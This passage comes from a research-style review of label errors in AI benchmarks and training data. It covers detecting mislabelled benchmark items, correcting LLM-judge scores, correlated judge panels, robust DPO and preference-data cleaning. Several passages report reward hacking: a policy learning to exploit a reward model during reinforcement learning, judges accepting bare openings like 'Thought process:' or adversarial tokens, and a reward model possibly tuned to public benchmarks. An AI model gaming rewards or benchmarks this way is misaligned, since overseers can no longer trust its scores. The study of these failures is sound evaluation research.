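where b is the question's difficulty and s measures how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The floor c is the matching rate of very weak models, and the ceiling d is the rate that an arbitrarily strong model would reach. Land and Bikel first estimate each model's ability from questions that fit the overall order of the models. They then fit every question twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. If the zero ceiling explains the answers better, they flag the question.

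They applied the method to 114 models released between 2023 and 2026 and to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Four test reward models and judges: RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The other three are GPQA Diamond (expert-written science questions) and multiple-choice versions of MATH and GSM8K.

The method flagged 874 questions. It flagged under 1% of the GSM8K word problems, but about 10% of RewardBench 2 and 32% of the hardest chat portion of RM-Bench. The answer keys for reward model tests therefore seem much less reliable than those for arithmetic tests.

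Excluding questions with no single best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled. This figure relies on labels from GPT-5.4, which considered the judgements of several strong models, rather than on a full human review. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the result, but strong models may still share mistakes. Counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key gave 91.5% precision, so most of the information comes from that disagreement.

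The method would also flag a correct key if the strongest models all gave the same plausible wrong answer, so Land and Bikel treat a flag as a reason for a person to check the question, not as proof that the label is wrong. The method needs many models. Among the 100 most suspicious items, precision fell from 98% with the full set of models to 85% with 15 and 71% with seven.

Manual review of the flagged questions found three recurring causes of label errors. Many errors came from mechanical rules for building the test. For example, RM-Bench pairs a good answer with one that contains a deliberate error, then varies the style. In some pairs the good answer is so short that the detailed flawed one could reasonably seem better. Other errors came unchanged from source datasets such as GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, and a single error sometimes reappeared in many generated variants. The remaining questions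 had no stable best answer, often because two options were equivalent.

### A reward model that matched the mistakes

The flagged questions also let researchers measure m for individual models. On the preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for other reward models. If 10% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, that difference would add 4 points to its score. The model ranks highly on RewardBench 2, where the method flagged about 10% of the questions.

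Land and Bikel give two possible explanations for the model's agreement with the wrong labels. Its 40 million training pairs came from public preference datasets, which overlap with the benchmarks' sources, so it may have been trained on the wrong labels by accident. Alternatively, its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks, through the synthetic data they generated or the versions they chose to keep. The model's answers alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and Skywork has not released the training data for this generation of models. A model could also agree with a benchmark's mistakes because it independently learned the same rule of thumb.

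The other five reward models showed no unusual agreement with wrong labels, and neither did Skywork's model on factual multiple-choice questions. The evidence is therefore limited to one model's scores on one kind of test, but it gives developers a reason to check whether a model agrees with known label errors before they treat a high leaderboard position as progress.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

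Tests without an answer key often use a model as a judge. If its error rates are known, simple algebra can correct the score. Sensitivity is the share of good responses that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad responses that it fails. If a share θ of the responses are truly good, the judge's pass rate is

p = sensitivity · θ + (1 − specificity) · (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which Rogan and Gladen first published in 1978:

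θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is J, the gap that determines whether a policy can learn from a verifier that makes random errors. Researchers estimate the two error rates from a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have also labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a method for dividing the calibration labels between good and bad responses to make the interval narrower.

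Suppose a judge passes 90% of good responses and fails 80% of bad ones. If it passes 69% of a model's responses, the correction gives 0.49 / 0.7, or 70%. Now suppose a second model writes more persuasive wrong answers, and the judge fails only half of them:

| Model | Truly good responses | Bad responses that the judge fails | Judge's pass rate | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 80% | 69% | 70% |
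| Persuasive | 60% | 50% | 74% | 77% |

Reusing the first model's calibration increases the error. The persuasive model is 10 points behind, but the judge scores it 5 points ahead. The correction widens that false lead to 7 points, because dividing by J magnifies the whole measured gap, including the remaining error.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls the condition for reusing a calibration the "judge-invariance assumption". This assumption is doubtful because both the verifier without reference answers and the human raters in the QuALITY experiment, described earlier, missed more mistakes by some models than by others.

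An alternative called PPI++ starts from human labels on a sample of the evaluated model's own responses. It then adjusts that estimate by

λ · (pass rate on the whole test − pass rate on the labelled sample)

where researchers choose λ to reduce random variation. If people judge 60% of the sample good and the judge passes 74% of the sample but 76% of the whole test, λ = 0.5 gives an estimate of 61%. The judge's leniency towards this model cancels in the subtraction, but every new model needs its own human labels.

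The correction can fail when a judge misses too many defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that looks for defects in the work of agents handling customers' transactions. In one batch, the judge reported no defects, although human review had confirmed 23. The reported defect rate, p, is then 0, and the formula gives zero or a negative number. When such a judge reports some defects, a sensitivity of about 20% implies that the true number could be around five times the reported number, but small errors in the estimated sensitivity change that multiplier considerably.

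### Nine judges, about two votes

Evaluators can poll several models to try to avoid relying on one judge's quirks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

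Kohli measured how strongly the judges' errors went together and calculated

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, it gives 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had the same individual error rates but made independent mistakes, the majority vote would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their mistakes were independent. These shared mistakes skewed toward one label. About half were false claims of contradiction, although only 16.5% of all the items were contradictions.

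The nine judges were more reliable when they all agreed, but much less reliable than their agreement suggests. The majority was wrong 37% of the time when at least one judge disagreed, and 9.1% of the time when all nine agreed. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong in only about 0.02% of unanimous cases.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little, because two models from the same company had only slightly more similar errors than two from different companies. The pair with the most similar errors was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges, with one exception. That method was unstable, doing better on one dataset but worse than a simple majority vote on another.

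Some of the correlation could come from ambiguous items, where the majority answer among 100 people is not really a correct answer. But on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, where the answers are more clear-cut, it was worth 1.99. The panel was right on 92.7% of those pairs and the best single judge on 95.5%, though identifying that judge requires correct labels. In all of these tasks, judges choose between fixed options, so their errors might be less similar when they grade essays or computer code.

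Correlated judges also limit how far developers can reduce their use of human labels. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

### From test accuracy to training results

Developers test judges and reward models partly to decide which one to train against. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy on a fixed dataset predicts the direction of training "only coarsely". In one study they survey, judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. A large difference in accuracy can therefore matter a great deal, but smaller differences are a poor guide to which judge to choose.

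A trained verifier called xVerify was far more accurate than the rule-based Math-Verify at classifying answers, but using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points more than using Math-Verify. A judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models, yet it trained better policies. Another reward model withstood deliberate attacks in a fixed test, but a policy still learned to exploit it during reinforcement learning.

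A reward model can gain several points by matching errors in the test labels, which could explain some of these surprises. Pairwise accuracy also changes little when corrupted labels alter a reward model's rankings. It gives every pair the same weight, whereas strong optimisation favours the few responses with the highest scores, even if the reward model is wrong about them.

Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that makes a similar point about verifiers. The accuracy that repeated sampling can eventually reach depends on how many correct answers the verifier still accepts when its threshold is strict enough to reject almost all wrong ones. Experiments with only a few samples per question cannot predict this accuracy, so a verifier that looks better in a small trial may do worse with many samples.

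## What cleaning and correction can repair

Developers can respond to label errors by adjusting the training formula, changing or removing suspect labels, or collecting better ones. How much each remedy helps depends on what they know about the errors. Knowing the overall error rate is enough to correct for random flips, but correcting for errors that follow a pattern requires knowing more about them.

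### Undoing a known flip rate

Suppose a fraction e of preference labels have flipped at random. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the DPO loss for these flips. If L is the ordinary loss for the recorded label and L′ is the loss for the opposite label, their version is

((1 − e) · L − e · L′) / (1 − 2e)

For example, if the policy's implied scores put response A 0.8 above response B, the ordinary loss is 0.37 when the label favours A and 1.17 when it favours B. With e = 0.2, the corrected losses are 0.10 and 1.44. If A is truly better, 80% of labels favour A and 20% favour B, so the corrected loss averages 0.37, the same as the ordinary loss with an error-free label. The correction therefore works on average, even though nobody knows which labels flipped.

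Label smoothing, an older technique, adds the second loss instead of subtracting it:

(1 − e) · L + e · L′

Smoothing makes the model less confident in every label but doesn't undo the flips. In the earlier example, where random flips lowered a 90% preference to 74%, the corrected loss brings the model back to 90%, while smoothing with the same e brings it to about 64%. Smoothing can still help, because a less confident model is less likely to memorise individual mistakes.

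No correction recovers the information that the flips destroyed. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound in which the policy's shortfall grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e), so a developer still needs more labels to reach the same quality. The developer also has to know the flip rate e. In practice, developers choose it by cross-validation, testing several values on held-out labels that may contain the same errors.

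Robust DPO did better than both plain DPO and smoothing on film reviews and HH-RLHF with artificially flipped labels. But with natural errors, it scored lower than plain DPO on all four datasets in *Clean First, Align Later*. On uncleaned HH-RLHF data, a separate reward model gave plain DPO an average score of 6.00 and robust DPO 4.24. Training settings may explain part of the gap, but robust DPO also assumes one flip rate for every pair, which natural errors don't fit.

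### Correcting a verifier's marks

Similar algebra applies to a verifier that makes random errors. A backward correction replaces each mark with

(mark − false-positive rate) / J

where J is again 1 minus the two error rates. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones, an acceptance becomes 1.29 and a rejection becomes −0.14. Correct responses then average 1 and wrong ones average 0. With error rates of 40% and 50%, however, J is only 0.1 and the marks become +6 and −4, so a few unlucky marks can dominate an update.

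A forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It can weight accepted responses by that rate, here +0.2, and rejected responses by the rate minus one, here −0.8. Correct responses then average zero whatever the false-positive rate, while wrong ones average −0.7, so training makes only the wrong ones less likely. Gupta and Joshi describe a method by Cai and colleagues that estimates the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small model.

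If the errors are random and J is positive, uncorrected marks push the policy in the right direction on each question. The corrections mainly restore the size of that push relative to other questions and to the KL penalty. GRPO's normalisation would cancel a simple rescaling of the marks, so both research teams apply their corrections after normalisation.

This may be why the gains with real verifiers are moderate. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points for Cai and colleagues' corrections. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated their reward models' error rates from labelled examples and gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. With artificial errors, their corrected Llama-3.2-1B beat the same model trained without errors. They suggest that the correction has a regularising effect, but they used only one random seed, so the result could also be chance.

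The approach fails when the errors are concentrated on particular questions. This is why the forward correction did not help when Zhu and Kang used reference answers drawn from the model's own mistakes, even though they gave it the true error rate. With an average error rate of 50%, a verifier can be reliable on half of the questions and always reward the model's usual mistake on the other half, so no single rate describes both halves.

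On the human errors in BIRD, the database-query dataset, models trained with the correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below models trained on rechecked labels. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, did significantly worse with the correction than without it. Rechecking worked because it fixed the wrong answers. It was also manageable at this scale, and the person proposing corrections and the person verifying them disagreed only twice.

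### Estimating where the errors are

Other methods try to estimate which labels are wrong. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, introduce flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), which gives each pair its own flip probability ε. A small logistic model estimates ε from the lengths of the responses, how predictable the policy finds them, and the policy's implied rewards. The loss is

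−log((1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p))

where p is the policy's estimate that the chosen response is truly better. At ε = 0.5 the pair has no effect, and above 0.5 training pushes against the recorded label. The method alternates between updating the flip model and updating the policy.

The researchers tested it by flipping labels with another logistic model of the same kind. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with FA-DPO ranked 78.9% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 66.6% for the best rival method. The advantage was much smaller with no added flips. A Pythia-1B policy scored 73.1%, compared with 70.8% for the best rival, and its responses won about as often as those of plain DPO. The large gains therefore come from correcting the type of error the method assumes.

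Pan and colleagues instead compare each label with the model's predictions for similar items. Their method, SelectiveRM, uses optimal transport, a technique for finding the cheapest way to match two collections. The cost of matching item i's label with the prediction for item j is

distance in meaning between i and j + loss between i's label and j's predicted score

SelectiveRM matches only a chosen fraction of the data and leaves out the labels that are hardest to match. On PKU-SafeRLHF data with deliberately flipped labels, it reduced the reward model's mean squared error from 0.089 to 0.057, while the best competing method reduced it to 0.062. A Qwen policy trained against the resulting reward model scored slightly higher on the safety test HarmBench (0.745 instead of 0.727). The best fraction to keep was roughly 1 minus the error rate, so developers still need an estimate of that rate.

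Both methods assume that correct labels form a more consistent pattern than wrong ones. The proof that FA-DPO's flip model converges also assumes that the policy already predicts true preferences accurately. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail if the errors resemble the patterns in clean data. They mention adversarial cases, but an ordinary shared bias could have the same effect, because the correct labels would then be the exceptions.

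FA-DPO also cannot represent raters who favour the longer response. Its length features are the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference between their lengths, so they do not show which response is longer. It can still represent raters who make more mistakes on long pairs.

### What the labels cannot reveal

No improvement to these algorithms would remove the underlying problem. Ferrara and colleagues proved that a bonus shared by all raters and a real preference can fit the labels equally well. A method that uses only the prompts, responses and labels must then give the same result in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one of them. Similarly, Gupta and Joshi report that when models learn from their own majority answers, techniques that stabilise the training can delay a collapse but can't correct a consensus that is systematically wrong.

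Separating a bias from a preference therefore requires outside information, such as trusted labels, knowledge that a certain feature should not matter, or evidence that does not depend on the raters' judgement. Many cleaning methods get this outside information from a pretrained judge, so the judge's accuracy limits what they can repair.

### Removing labels or flipping them

PrefCleanBench, the benchmark in *Clean First, Align Later*, compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data. For each method, the researchers trained Llama3-8B with DPO on cleaned versions of four datasets. A reward model that took no part in the cleaning then scored the responses:

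| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Six reward models vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Six reward models vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o judges, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o judges, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Removing every pair where most of the six reward models disagreed with the label gave the highest average score on all four datasets. But when GPT-4o compared the responses directly, keeping only the prompts with the most complex instructions did better on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF.

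Five of the methods have both a removal version and a flipping version. Across the four datasets, removal had the higher average score in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Flipping a label helps only if the other response is better. When the researchers read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had rejected, they found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Neither response to such a prompt is likely to be good, and some of the rejected labels were correct.

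Some results are hard to explain by label quality alone. Removing only the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs that all six reward models rejected, a more cautious rule than a majority vote, lowered the score from 6.32 to 3.27. This suggests that scores also depend heavily on other details of training, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

The evidence on flipping labels also conflicts. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and flipped the 25% of labels that it contradicted. A policy trained with DPO on the flipped data beat a supervised fine-tuned model in 55.7% of comparisons, up from 51.0% with the original labels. With 20% of the labels flipped in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, the rate rose from 59.4% to 60.2%. But a very similar method in PrefCleanBench lowered the HH-RLHF score from 6.00 to 5.25. The two experiments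 used different policies and quality measures, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

### When the committee is biased too

A committee of reward models can make labels more accurate on average while making a bias worse. Suppose the raters from an earlier example label 100 pairs. They are wrong on 12 of the 20 pairs where the worse response is longer and on 8 of the other 80. Suppose also that the committee always prefers the longer response in the first group and is always right in the second.

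Removing every label the committee rejects deletes eight correct labels from the first group and eight wrong ones from the second. The error rate falls from 20% to 14%, but every remaining label in the first group favours the longer, worse response, up from 60% before cleaning. Flipping the rejected labels instead would leave the error rate at 20%, and every error would favour the longer response.

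PrefCleanBench doesn't test whether this happened. The paper notes that, without ground truth, it could not measure how many of the removed labels were wrong. It argues that using several judges reduces exposure to any one model's bias, which is true of biases the judges don't share. But all six judges came from near the top of the same leaderboard, and the model that scored the results was also a reward model. If it shared the judges' biases, it would have given high scores to policies trained on the labels they chose. A developer could check for imported bias by comparing how often the labels favour longer, list-heavy or flattering responses before and after cleaning.

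### A small number of trusted labels

Correct labels for even a small part of the data can reveal errors that can't be detected from the rest. *RLTHF* proposes a way to choose which pairs people should check. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model is trained on those labels. The procedure keeps the labels that the reward model's scores strongly support, flips those they strongly contradict, and sends people the pairs closest to the flipped ones. It then trains a new reward model and repeats the process.

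On HH-RLHF, five rounds without human labels raised the reward model's accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%. With human labels, it reached 87.7%, but this gain depended on repeating the human labels four times in the training data and leaving out doubtful machine labels. Without those two steps, accuracy reached only 75.8%. A few correct labels can have little effect when mixed with many wrong ones.

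The researchers made the "human" labels in these experiments by flipping 25% of the stored labels to match a reward model. This probably made the labels easier for another reward model to learn, which would inflate the accuracy figures. The method could also miss a consistent error by GPT-4o, because the reward model would learn that error and strongly support the labels containing it. People check less than 0.1% of the data from that part of the ranking.

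Random checks don't have this blind spot. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes auditing a random share of the responses a verifier accepts. Suppose the verifier accepts 600 responses, and each has a 25% chance of being audited. If the auditors find 30 wrong responses, each counts four times, so the estimated total is 120 wrongly rewarded responses. This estimate is correct on average even if the verifier's errors are systematic, provided the auditors are right. Training can then subtract the estimated effect of these responses from each update. Because the auditors see only accepted responses, they can't find correct ones that the verifier rejected.

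Random checks are good for measuring errors, but targeted checks can repair more per label. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model learned from its own majority answers and researchers supplied correct answers to 20% of the problems. The correct answers prevented a collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. Trusted labels can also come from a perfect verifier used on some training steps, as in the arithmetic experiments.

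### Features that should not matter

If developers know that a feature should not affect quality, they can train on counterfactual pairs, which contain two versions of a response that differ only in that feature. The true rewards are then equal, so any difference in the reward model's scores is the bonus it gives the feature. If half of the labels favour each version, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the bonus is zero. But if every label favours the version without the feature, the loss keeps falling as the penalty for the feature grows, so the model may penalise the feature too much.

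Bharadwaj and colleagues used pairs of the second kind to reduce their reward models' biases. But people liked structured answers, so using these pairs to penalise lists could remove a real preference. The penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose for agreeing with false beliefs also depends on the developer knowing which behaviour to discourage.

Similar training can repair model judges, some of which accept a response that contains only an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers trained a judge on cut-off responses labelled as wrong. That judge accepted such openings only 0.1% of the time, but the researchers did not train a policy against it.

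Another study trained a judge on tokens that had fooled it, then used the judge in GRPO. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the repaired judge prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. But a new search found other tokens that repaired judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. This kind of training mainly protects against tricks developers have already found.

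### Collecting labels differently

Asking raters the same question twice, with the responses in the opposite order, would expose some errors before training. If a rater makes independent random errors on 20% of pairs, the two answers will match 68% of the time:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

A developer could repeat some questions and use how often a rater's answers match to estimate the flip rate that robust DPO needs. Swapping the order of the two responses in the repeat would also reveal a preference for the left-hand one. But a rater who always picks the longer response would match perfectly and appear completely reliable. The case for repeat questions rests on this arithmetic rather than on a training experiment.

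Judging responses on separate criteria has some experimental support, since the checklist judge described earlier trained better policies than specialised reward models did. The quality of the criteria also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that policies scored 32.0 on HealthBench when trained with rubrics written without reference answers, and 35.9 when the rubrics were written with reference answers. Having human raters score accuracy and presentation separately might keep them from overlooking a wrong total because the working is tidy, unless raters who like the presentation also give higher marks for accuracy. Developers could also give raters a "both are bad" option. It is still uncertain how either change would affect a trained policy.

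Adding raters helps only if their errors differ, and the errors of the nine model judges in Kohli's panel rarely did. More sophisticated voting barely improved that panel's results, but Gupta and Joshi cite another method of combining correlated judges that beat majority voting on most benchmarks. Neither study trained a policy on the combined judgements.

Raters are more likely to make different errors if they use different evidence. In one experiment in the survey, a model proposed its majority answer to each mathematics problem, and the proof checker Lean tested it. Policies trained this way scored an average of 35.40 across nine benchmarks, close to the 35.56 for policies trained on correct answers. Even a weak second source can help. In another experiment, only 25% to 39% of the answers a software tool approved were correct. Giving those answers more weight in the majority vote improved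 results for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding the answers the tool rejected made results worse.
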